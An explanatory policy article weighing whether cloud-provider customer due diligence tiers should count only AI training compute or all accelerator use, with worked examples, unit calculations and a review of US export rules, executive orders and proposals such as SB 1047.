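# Whether inference and non-AI workloads should count toward cloud compute due diligence tiers

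## What compute-based due diligence tiers measure

Compute-based due diligence tiers are a proposed way for cloud companies to vet customers who rent AI chips. Each tier covers a range of rented computing power (or "compute"), and the company must find out more about customers in higher tiers.

The chips that train AI models also run finished models for the public, and other customers use them to simulate the weather, render films or mine cryptocurrency. A compute-based tier scheme must specify whether it counts all of that work or only AI training, and the choice affects which customers get closer checks. As of December 2026, no law appears to set such tiers. Researchers have proposed them, and US export rules contain thresholds that look similar but serve a different purpose.

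### Renting chips and checking customers

An accelerator is a chip built to do many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual reference point. A data centre full of accelerators costs so much up front that many AI developers instead rent them from cloud providers (also called compute providers) such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or CoreWeave. The customer opens an account, chooses the type and number of machines, and logs in over a network. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) reports that cloud providers bill on-demand machines by anything from the second to the hour, and reserved machines by periods of days to months.

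The customer then installs its own software. The provider maintains the building, the hardware and the network. Under its own terms of service, it does not look at the customer's code or data unless it has to repair something or a court or agency compels it to. So the provider knows exactly how many chips a customer has and for how long. It knows much less about what the chips are computing, though it can infer something from signals such as power draw and network traffic.

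Due diligence here means finding out who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the chips for. To establish identity, a provider collects names, addresses, payment details and sometimes government identification. Ownership is harder to establish because a shell company can have a genuine name and address, so the provider has to look for the beneficial owner, the person or firm that ultimately controls the customer. For purpose, the provider relies mostly on the customer's declaration, which it may later try to verify. Banks have long made such checks, known as know-your-customer (KYC), and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require them of compute providers.

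Banks also have a heavier version, "enhanced due diligence", for riskier customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a firm and its owners. No cloud company could do that for every student who rents one chip for an afternoon, so it needs a way to choose which customers to investigate, and the volume of compute they use is an obvious candidate. Egan and Heim want a threshold that covers developers of the most capable models but not other customers. They reason that more computation typically produces a more capable model. Heim and colleagues expect that only a few of any provider's customers will have enough hardware to train such a model. Volume is also hard to fake, because a customer can give a false name or disguise its location but has little or no way to alter the provider's billing records.

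Compute volume is still only a proxy for danger. Someone who adapts a freely available model to a harmful purpose may need very few chips, and Egan and Heim concede that their scheme would not capture every AI model under development.

### Four customers with the same rental

Suppose that four customers each rent 1,000 H100s for 90 days from the same provider.

Suppose a start-up uses cloud compute to pre-train a language model. Training is any computation that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a very large dataset and software adjusts the weights to improve its predictions, until the data or the budget runs out. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, usually to teach it a particular task or style.

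When a laboratory uses reinforcement learning to improve an existing model, the model attempts problems, and a program or another model scores each attempt, called a rollout. An update then shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning is awkward to count because producing a rollout doesn't change the weights.

A chatbot company that runs a trained model for its users is doing inference. The model's weights stay fixed, and each question starts a new computation that produces an answer. The users rent no accelerators, so the cloud provider's customer is the chatbot company.

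A climate institute uses H100s to simulate the atmosphere, with no AI model involved. This is an ordinary use of the chip, which NVIDIA advertises for both scientific computing and chatbot inference on the same product page.

Heim and colleagues divide AI work into design, training, enhancement and deployment, and use "training" to mean only pre-training. They class fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as enhancement, and trial runs of different model designs as design. A rule that covered only training in this sense could exclude the laboratory entirely, while a rule that covered every change to a model's weights would include it.

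### Three units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication in the format computers use for numbers with fractional parts. Total FLOP is the usual measure of a training run's size, and FLOP per second measures speed.

Chip makers quote a peak speed, which the online technical note *peak FLOPS* calculates for the H100. The chip has 528 tensor cores, which are units for matrix arithmetic. Each core completes 512 combined multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, counted as 1,024 operations, and the clock runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these gives about 989 trillion operations per second (989 teraFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia also publishes a figure twice as high, which assumes that two in every four values are zeros the chip can skip.

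Accelerator-hours are a simpler measure, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the hours rented. Each of the four customers uses 1,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days, or 2.16 million accelerator-hours. Clouds usually bill in this unit, so the figure already exists for every customer. But an hour on an old, slow chip counts the same as an hour on a new one.

Total processing performance, or TPP, comes from US export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) contains the definition:

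TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the numbers)

The 2 in the formula counts the multiplication and the addition in each multiply-accumulate step, so the first two terms together equal the teraFLOP/s on the chip's data sheet. For an H100, TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from getting a higher score for working on shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its TPP is the same either way. BIS tells licence applicants to calculate aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of each chip, an instruction reproduced in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. A thousand H100s therefore have about 15.8 million TPP.

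TPP does not account for how long a customer holds the chips. A customer who holds 1,000 H100s for an hour has the same aggregate TPP as one who holds them for a year.

| Unit | Calculation for each customer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours | 1,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days | 2.16 million |
| Aggregate TPP | 1,000 chips × 15,800 | about 15.8 million |
| FLOP (peak, 16-bit) | 1,000 chips × 989 × 10^12 per second × 7.776 million seconds | about 7.7 × 10^24 |

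### The compute budget

The last row of the table is what Heim and colleagues call a compute budget, the most computation a customer could have done with the hardware it rented. Their general formula has one more term:

compute budget = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × rental time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reach. With utilisation at 1, the formula gives the most operations the customer could have run on those chips, across all its jobs combined. No single job can exceed that total. The provider can therefore use billing data alone, without knowing what the jobs were, to rule out that either the start-up or the climate institute trained a model with 10^25 FLOP of 16-bit arithmetic on these chips.

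The ceiling covers only one provider's chips, so a customer who splits a training run between two clouds stays under it at each. It also depends on the number format. Developers can do some AI work in 8-bit arithmetic, and NVIDIA lists the H100's tensor cores as twice as fast in that format, so the ceiling for such work would be about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The 16-bit figure is far too high for the climate institute. Scientific simulations commonly need more than 16 bits of precision, and the H100 performs only about 67 teraFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic outside its tensor cores, according to *peak FLOPS*. A simulation that ran entirely that way could perform at most 5.2 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, about a fifteenth of the budget the provider would record.

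Real workloads also run below peak performance. At 34 per cent utilisation, a figure Heim and colleagues use, each customer's budget drops to about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a better estimate of what a typical customer did, but it is not an upper bound, because a customer with well-tuned software could exceed it. A provider can get a more accurate figure by measuring how busy the chips were, but it must still divide that activity among jobs to tell how much of it was training.

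### Tiers, reporting thresholds and licence thresholds

A due diligence tier determines how much a provider must learn about a customer. A reporting threshold determines when a company must tell the government about an activity. A licence threshold determines when a transaction needs the government's permission in advance. People mix them up because all three can be set in FLOP or TPP.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the best-known reporting threshold. It required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of that size would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. At 989 teraFLOP/s per chip, the same assumptions give about 38,000, so their estimate implies a slower chip. The four customers are far below either figure. Even at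 peak speed, 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^26 operations.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) set a licence threshold that took effect on November 19, 2026. It applies to exports and transfers of advanced chips to data centres that the exporter knows will supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 12 million aggregate TPP, at one data centre or across several linked ones. That is about 760 H100s. If any of the four customers were a Chinese company, its 1,000 chips would put the data centre over the threshold, whether it used them for one day or 90. BIS exempts one kind of use, commercial recommender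 systems such as those of online shops and social media companies, so climate simulation is not exempt.

The same rental can be a thirteenth of the size that used to trigger a report and well above the size that now triggers a licence. The reporting threshold was about how large a model someone had trained, while the licence threshold is about how much computing capacity certain foreign companies can reach.

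US rules require customer checks, but the checks do not grow with volume. BIS's November rule tells data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including on indirect ownership from embargoed countries. A January 2026 BIS rule allows some chip exports to China on the condition that the company receiving the chips runs "rigorous" KYC to prevent unauthorised remote use. In early 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud providers. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had tiers only for countries, and BIS never enforced it before formally rescinding it this November.

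### What the counting rule changes

The provider bills each of the four customers for 1,000 H100s over 90 days, or 2.16 million accelerator-hours. If it assigns tiers by training alone, the start-up goes into a high tier, the chatbot company and the climate institute are left out, and the laboratory's place depends on whether its rollouts count as training. If the provider counts all use, all four go into the same tier, and the climate institute has to document its owners just as the start-up does. As a compromise, the provider could choose which customers to question based on their total use, then decide how much to ask based on each customer's declared and tested use.

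Policymakers can easily include inference and non-AI workloads in a tier by accident. Egan and Heim wrote their proposal to oversee the development of new models and put inference outside its scope. But they would have providers convert billed chip-hours into operations and compare the total with the threshold, and on that measure the start-up and the climate institute are the same size.

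## The case for counting only training

The argument for counting only training starts from the purpose of the checks. If a government wants early warning of dangerous new AI models, it needs to know which customers are making them. A chatbot company that runs an existing model isn't making one, and neither is a climate institute, so investigating them wastes the provider's time and its customers' goodwill.

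Supporters made this case mainly in 2023 and 2024, and mostly about rules for AI developers. Unlike developers, cloud providers often do not know what has been trained.

### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the fullest defence of training compute as a measure. The argument rests on a chain of correlations. Models trained with more compute have a lower loss, a measure of their prediction errors, and the improvement is regular enough that researchers describe it with formulas called scaling laws. A model with a lower loss usually does better at practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals, and its failures do more damage because more people rely on it. On this view, new dangers should appear first in the largest training runs.

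Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They acknowledge that it only loosely predicts a model's capabilities, which in turn only loosely predict harm. Some abilities appear abruptly as models scale, and a few get worse before they improve. The harm a capability does also depends on who wants to use it and how well society can cope.

Proponents prefer training compute as a measure, despite its limits, because a regulator can get it early and at low cost. A developer can estimate it from the model's design and the amount of data before the model exists, when its capabilities can't yet be tested. Training compute is also hard to game, because using less of it with the same algorithms produces a weaker model, whereas a developer may be able to lower a model's score on a capability test without weakening the model much.

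Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold only as an initial filter. Developers above it would notify the regulator and test their models, and the safeguards they need would depend on the test results. Heim and Koessler compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU assess their risks. A high user count makes a platform worth examining but doesn't show that it is harmful. Their general principle is that a crude measure should trigger inexpensive requirements. Customer checks fit that principle fairly well, since answering questions about ownership costs a company much less than a ban or a licence application.

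Using more compute also costs more, so the burden should fall on few companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the compute for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, assuming an optimistic price of $1.80 an hour for an H100. At that price, the start-up, the laboratory, the chatbot company and the climate institute would each pay about $3.9 million to rent its 1,000 chips for 90 days.

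Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, estimate that 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, and conclude that no individual, university laboratory or start-up would buy that much. Their minimum is oddly low because the calculation behind it uses 2 × 10^25 operations, an estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. At the same price and utilisation, 10^26 operations would cost more than $500 million. The correction strengthens their argument, because even fewer customers could pay that.

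Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, so the laboratory's reinforcement learning would not count. They point out that scaling laws describe pre-training and give no basis for adding other kinds of compute to the total. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and the highest share they knew of was 14 per cent, apart from one small robotics model. Companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and a rule that made them recount each time would cover many more companies.

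A count that leaves out work done after pre-training can understate a model's capabilities. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They would test the improved model rather than change the count. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act instead includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the total. The argument that later training uses too little compute to matter was reasonable in 2024, but it has become much weaker as developers have put more compute into reinforcement learning.

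### Why not watch deployment instead?

Governments regulate most products when companies sell or use them. Sastry and colleagues expect AI rules to cover deployment too, but they don't think such rules can prevent the worst harms without controls on development.

Counting inference is difficult partly because deployments can be hard to find. Serving a chatbot to millions of people takes thousands of chips, but one copy of a model may need only a few dozen. If a developer publishes the weights or a thief steals them, anyone with the weights and that much hardware can run the model anywhere. A large training run is harder to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips working together, usually in one data centre.

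Harm also need not grow with the amount of inference. A model that helps someone design a pathogen may need to do so only once, after which the design can spread without the model. A provider that counted inference would put a chatbot company in a high tier for serving ordinary users at scale, and could miss a criminal group running a single copy of a more dangerous model. Sastry and colleagues do acknowledge that compute records could be used to identify who has the largest inference capacity, which may correlate with some risks.

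They also worry about the effects of broad controls on everyone else, including loss of privacy, slower economic growth and more power for whoever controls the chips. The first safeguard they recommend is to "exclude small-scale AI compute and non-AI compute from governance". This helps the climate institute less than it seems to, because their explanation mostly concerns consumer hardware and chips not made for AI, and the institute is running its simulation on H100s. They also say that inspectors could distinguish the computing behind frontier models from other work fairly easily, which would help the institute if true.

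### The 10^26 line

Executive Order 14110 put much of this thinking into practice. Developers had to report planned and ongoing training runs above 10^26 operations, explain how they protected the models' weights, and share the results of safety tests. According to Sastry and colleagues, no publicly known model had been trained with that much compute by February 2024, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models.

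Each of the four customers has a compute budget below 8 per cent of the 10^26-operation threshold. To reach it in 90 days, a customer would need about 13,000 H100s running at peak speed. A provider that started its checks at that threshold could skip all four customers, including the start-up, the only one pre-training a model.

The order also set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because they could be used to design weapons. If the start-up were training on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, its chips could pass that threshold in about 28 hours. Even a rule that counts only training may therefore need to distinguish between kinds of training.

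It may not be safe to ignore a start-up with 1,000 chips, because it could train a capable model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train DeepSeek-V3, which they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. The start-up could reach that total at peak speed but would fall slightly short at 34 per cent utilisation. They also cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in early 2024 would take about 6 × 10^24 two and a half years later, which the start-up could also reach at peak speed.

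Sastry and colleagues respond that better algorithms also help the richest developers, so the most capable models will still come from a few companies as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. A high threshold covers those companies, and everyone else gets some time to prepare before the same capabilities become cheap.

That works well if the aim is to see new capabilities when they first appear. It helps less if the concern is who can reach a fixed level of capability, such as useful help with a biological weapon. Addressing that concern would mean lowering the threshold each year, which would cover more and more customers. Heim and Koessler discuss adjustments in both directions and don't settle which should take priority.

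One of the order's reporting requirements covered more than training. Companies had to report any large computing cluster in one data centre that had fast enough connections between machines and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The duty applied to anyone who had such a cluster, and Heim and Koessler note that the owner could use it to deploy models as well as to train them.

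For cloud companies, the order combined the two tests. A provider would have to report a foreign customer that trained a model above 10^26 operations on a cluster of that size. A customer could therefore have trained such a model over 90 days on a cluster of 13,000 H100s without being reported.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as he reported to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). His Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, creates a category of "covered frontier models" for closer government attention. It relies on voluntary oversight and does not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

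### The Commerce Department's cloud rule

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), to carry out the cloud part of the order. The rule would require US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report certain training by those customers to the government.

The two duties had different origins. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the proposal implemented Executive Order 13984 and parts of Order 14110. Trump had signed Order 13984 in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using American servers anonymously. Hackers don't need much compute, so it made sense to check identities whatever the customer rented.

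Only the reporting duty depended on training. Providers would have to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", in the wording FedScoop quoted. The report would include the customer's name, address, phone number and IP address.

If all four customers were foreign, the provider would have to check who each of them was. It would not have to report the chatbot company or the climate institute, however many chips they rented, because neither was training a model. It would have to report the start-up and the laboratory, which were training models, only if those models were large and capable enough, and they were not at the order's threshold of 10^26.

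The provider would also have had to make resellers abroad keep similar records. The records listed in Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) include the means and source of payment, an email address and phone number, and the IP address and time of each access that helped to verify who owned the account. The order let the Commerce Secretary exempt particular resellers, types of account or types of customer, so the government could have narrowed the checks without changing the order.

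The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, submitted *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* on April 29, 2024, the last day of BIS's public comment period. IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, means renting out raw computing capacity. The foundation agreed that foreign attackers should not be able to exploit American clouds, but argued that several flaws would make the proposal ineffective.

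BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule by December 2026. The training reports lost their legal basis when Trump revoked Order 14110. The identity checks are still authorized by Order 13984, so the Commerce Department could in principle finish that half of the rule alone. Providers would then check the identities of foreign customers without counting their training or any other workload.

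### What SB 1047 would have counted

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, mainly targeted developers of "covered models", broadly those that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. But the bill also had a clause for companies that operated large computing clusters, and that clause applied whether or not anyone intended to train a model.

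Whenever a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, whether or not it was training one, the operator would have had to collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. If the customer used that much compute repeatedly, the operator would have had to validate the information and repeat the assessment each time.

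The bill based its threshold on training but counted all use. A chatbot company renting 13,000 H100s for 90 days would have had to answer the same questions as a developer renting them to train a model, and could have explained only afterward that it wasn't training anything. The four customers, with 1,000 chips each, would have been well below the threshold.

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he argued that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. His objection also applies to training-only tiers. Sastry and colleagues give an example from the other side of the argument, in which researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat model with $200 and a single chip.

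### Banning large runs and allowing inference

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take the distinction between training and inference much further. They want the United States and China to lead an international agreement that stops anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until it is safe to do so. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

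Their definition of training is wider than Heim and Koessler's and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Further training of an existing model would have its own, lower limit of 10^23 operations. The reason is that developers have already published the weights of many powerful models, so governments can't stop people from running them but may be able to stop people from substantially improving them.

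Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models, because they want to preserve the benefits of current AI and say that controls on inference would be more invasive. But they say governments must control inference as well as training if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, or one that can do a substantial part of AI development. They saw early signs of trouble in OpenAI's o-series models, which improve their answers by using more compute during inference. Their case for leaving inference alone therefore depends on governments acting before anyone trains such a model.

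The lower limits would greatly change the four customers' positions. The table shows how long 1,000 H100s would take to reach each limit at their peak 16-bit speed.

| Line | Operations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed agreement, approval and monitoring | 10^22 | 2.8 hours |
| Proposed agreement, limit on further training | 10^23 | 28 hours |
| Proposed agreement, ban | 10^24 | 12 days |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 117 days |
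| Executive Order 14110, report | 10^26 | 3.2 years |

The start-up could not legally finish a run that used its whole rental. The laboratory would hit its limit on the second day if its rollouts counted as training, which seems likely because the definition of a training run covers the whole reinforcement learning process. The chatbot company could keep serving its users, and the climate institute could continue its simulation.

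They would still face oversight, though. Under the proposal, any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. This would apply to any hardware above that threshold that could be configured to train or run AI, and Scher and colleagues don't try to distinguish AI chips from other chips here. Inspectors would have the same physical access to the climate institute's H100s as to the start-up's.

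The plan limits only training, but it monitors all large collections of AI chips because inspectors can't enforce the limits without knowing what the chips are being used for.

### How would the provider know?

The main objection to counting only training is that the provider must know what the customer is using the chips for. Heim and Koessler list outside verification among the advantages of training compute, and say that a provider can check the amount without seeing the customer's code. That is true of total compute, but a bill doesn't show how much of it was used for training.

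A provider often doesn't need to know how much of a customer's compute goes to training, because the customer's total compute is an upper limit on it. With a threshold of 10^26, the provider can clear all four customers from their bills and question only those who rent 13 times as much. With a threshold of 10^24, it can't clear any of them that way. A high threshold makes training-only counting less burdensome for customers and workable for providers, and each reduction makes it harder to apply.

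Supporters can reply that the provider should ask the remaining customers what they are running. The chatbot company can say that it is serving a model, name the product and accept a penalty for lying. Honest customers lose little by this, but the provider still needs a way to catch dishonest ones.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a strict version for agreements between countries. A data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, and inspectors would re-run some of the declared jobs to check the entries. They would then confirm that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a banned training run, so they would not have to account for every hour.

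Re-running jobs needs the customer's code and a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They were thinking of governments trying to deceive each other, but a cloud company checking a commercial customer could probably manage with less. It could compare the customer's declaration with signals it can already read, such as power use and temperature. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on such readings, and it distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy.

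## The case for counting all accelerator use

A provider that counts all accelerator use doesn't need a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's. Counting all use is crude, but the provider can do it for every customer with records it already keeps, and the result doesn't depend on whether the customer is honest about its work.

### What the billing records hold

The provider's own systems log every rental, and the customer supplies none of the figures. The customer will dispute a bill that is too high, and the provider's accountants will look for the missing revenue if a bill is too low, so mistakes in either direction tend to surface.

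Heim and colleagues stress that providers already have most of the information needed for the calculation and that it isn't confidential, so no one has to open the customer's files.

Counting only training leaves more customers alone, but it requires the provider to learn more about what each one is doing. To exclude the chatbot company, the provider has to ask what it runs and then check the answer, using power and network readings or, in the strict version that Scher and Thiergart describe, re-running some of the jobs. Counting the company's use would require only its invoice. A hospital that keeps patient records on rented machines might well prefer proving who owns it to letting the provider examine its workloads. Counting all use would avoid that examination, but more customers would have to show who owns them.

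Basing tiers on billed accelerator use also lets a provider assign them sooner. A customer who reserves 1,000 H100s for 90 days commits to that amount before the first job starts, so the provider can finish its checks before it hands over the machines. A count of training operations starts at zero and rises as the work runs. If the threshold were 10^24 operations, the customer would cross it after nearly 12 days at peak speed, and the provider would begin its checks when the model already existed.

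### Why a total is hard to evade

A customer's compute budget is an upper limit on any training run the customer could be hiding. Counting all use also removes most of the incentive to lie about the work, because passing off training as inference no longer puts the customer in a lower tier, as it does when only training counts.

The chatbot company might not even need to lie. Suppose it serves mostly European users and needs few of its chips between midnight and eight in the morning. If it trained a model in those hours on all 1,000 chips, it could perform up to 2.6 × 10^24 operations over the 90 days, not far below the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-V3. It could still say truthfully that it rented the chips to run a chatbot. A provider that counts only training would have to notice the change every night, while one that counts all use would have checked the company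 at the start.

Counting all use also avoids arguments over definitions, which arise again with each new training method. Heim and Koessler would leave out the laboratory's reinforcement learning, while Scher and colleagues would include it, but the laboratory's bill is the same either way.

A data centre's usage records can be accurate to the second even when the customer named on the bill is a front for someone else. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China in breach of export controls. Whether or not that is true, a provider that rented Megaspeed a hall full of servers would see one large Singaporean customer. The volume of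 use would give the provider reason to look more closely, and it would then need to identify the companies behind that customer through due diligence.

The count leaves out companies that buy answers from a hosted model. They usually pay by the token (a short piece of text), and the accelerator-hours appear on the bill of whoever runs the model.

### How cloud rental came under US export controls

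No due diligence scheme in force appears to use an all-use count, but US export controls have been moving toward one.

US export controls on chips first applied to the physical chip. In a January 2009 advisory opinion on how its rules apply, BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud fell outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a data centre could therefore rent out chips remotely to customers in a country where shipping the same chips would have needed a licence.

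That opinion became much more valuable to Chinese companies after October 2022, when BIS began restricting advanced chips for China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for buyers who want to get around the hardware controls.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, officially the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions. One exception, for small quantities, let an exporter send any one final recipient up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips per calendar year without a licence, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s. The allowance was a plain sum of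 chip speeds, so an AI developer and a weather service would have used it up at the same rate. BIS gave up on enforcing the rule in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its policy on hardware exports while asking more about remote use. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chip exports to China and Macau, including exports of Nvidia's H200, which has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed. BIS required the companies receiving the chips to check their customers, and applicants had to list certain remote users.

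That same week the House passed the Remote Access Security Act. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would give BIS authority over foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or the cloud. In November, without waiting for the Senate, BIS found another way to regulate cloud rental, by attaching a condition to the chips.

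### The rule of November 2026

The new section, 15 CFR 744.24, still applies the licence requirement to the export or transfer of chips. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from China or another listed country. BIS decides applications case by case. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking.

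The condition still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre later begins supplying that much compute to such companies, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if, as Morrison Foerster points out, they had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already above that threshold when BIS published the rule have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

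Operators can't avoid the rules by spreading the chips over several buildings, because BIS adds together "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't help either. BIS normally exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but it has withheld that exemption here.

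Under a due diligence tier, an operator would use compute volume to decide which customers' ownership to investigate. The November rule reverses this order. An operator can't add up the compute it supplies to Chinese-owned companies until it knows which customers are Chinese-owned, so it has to ask about ownership well below the 12 million TPP threshold. It then uses the total to determine whether anyone needs a licence. The threshold therefore does little to limit how many customers an overseas data centre must check, which is the main purpose of a tier.

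BIS explains the rule as a control on computing power in foreign data centres, and sending a chip from one American city to another isn't an export. A Chinese company that rents H100s in Virginia therefore seems to fall outside the rule. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the House bill as an attempt to bring some foreign use of US-based computers under export controls.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

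It takes 759 H100s to cross the threshold. For other chips, the number depends on their speed. Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, performs 312 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The GB200 version of Blackwell, the generation after the H100, performs about 2,500 teraFLOP/s.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | about 758 |
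| Blackwell (GB200) | about 40,000 | about 300 |

Nvidia sells the GB200 in racks of 72 chips, so a little over four racks reach the threshold. If BIS doesn't change the threshold, each generation of chips will bring smaller installations over it.

Suppose the provider's data centre is in Malaysia and all four customers have parent companies in Shanghai. With 1,000 H100s, each customer is about a third over the threshold, so the data centre would need a licence to serve any one of them.

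If each of the four customers cut its rental to 750 chips, each would have 11.9 million TPP and be under the threshold, but together they would have 47.5 million. The combined total matters only if BIS adds customers together, and its explanation of the rule is ambiguous, referring to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. Morrison Foerster's advice to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese-owned customers from the rest suggests that operators should prepare for the stricter reading. Under that reading, the rule counts all of the data centre's business with listed countries, so it can apply even if no single customer is large.

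Because TPP ignores time, this threshold would be a poor model for customer tiers. At peak speed, a customer with 759 H100s could perform about 6.5 × 10^22 operations in a day. A customer that kept 700 for two years could perform 4.4 × 10^25, several hundred times as many, without reaching 12 million TPP. A provider that counted accelerator-hours would rank the second customer above the first. This is less of a problem for licences, since BIS has to decide before the chips ship, when nobody knows how long a customer will stay.

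### Training, inference and hosted models

BIS describes its aim in two ways. In the rule's summary, the aim is to prevent companies in countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models. Later, BIS says it wants to control computing power that these companies could use for "training or running" such models, and it lists cyber-espionage, weapons development and disinformation among the dangers. The second description fits the rule better, because BIS defines "significant" compute as an amount of TPP, which doesn't depend on what the chips are used for. A Chinese company that did nothing but inference on 1,000 H100s would count in full.

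Hardware type is not an obvious way to separate training from inference. In its comments on the Diffusion Rule, SIA (2025), the US chip industry's trade association, described AI accelerators as highly effective for both.

An export-control agency also has a reason to count all compute. The November rule is part of a contest over how much computing power China can use. Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), compare all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. They estimate that if Washington enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 exports, the American advantage in 2027 would double from 6 times to 12 times. If it instead steers Chinese customers to large American cloud companies, the advantage would peak at 7 times in 2027 and shrink to 5 or 3 times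 by 2030, depending on how well China's own chip production grows. Neither estimate depends on how much of the compute goes to training. Chips that run a chatbot this month can train a model next month, so the distinction between training and other uses matters little to an agency concerned with national capacity.

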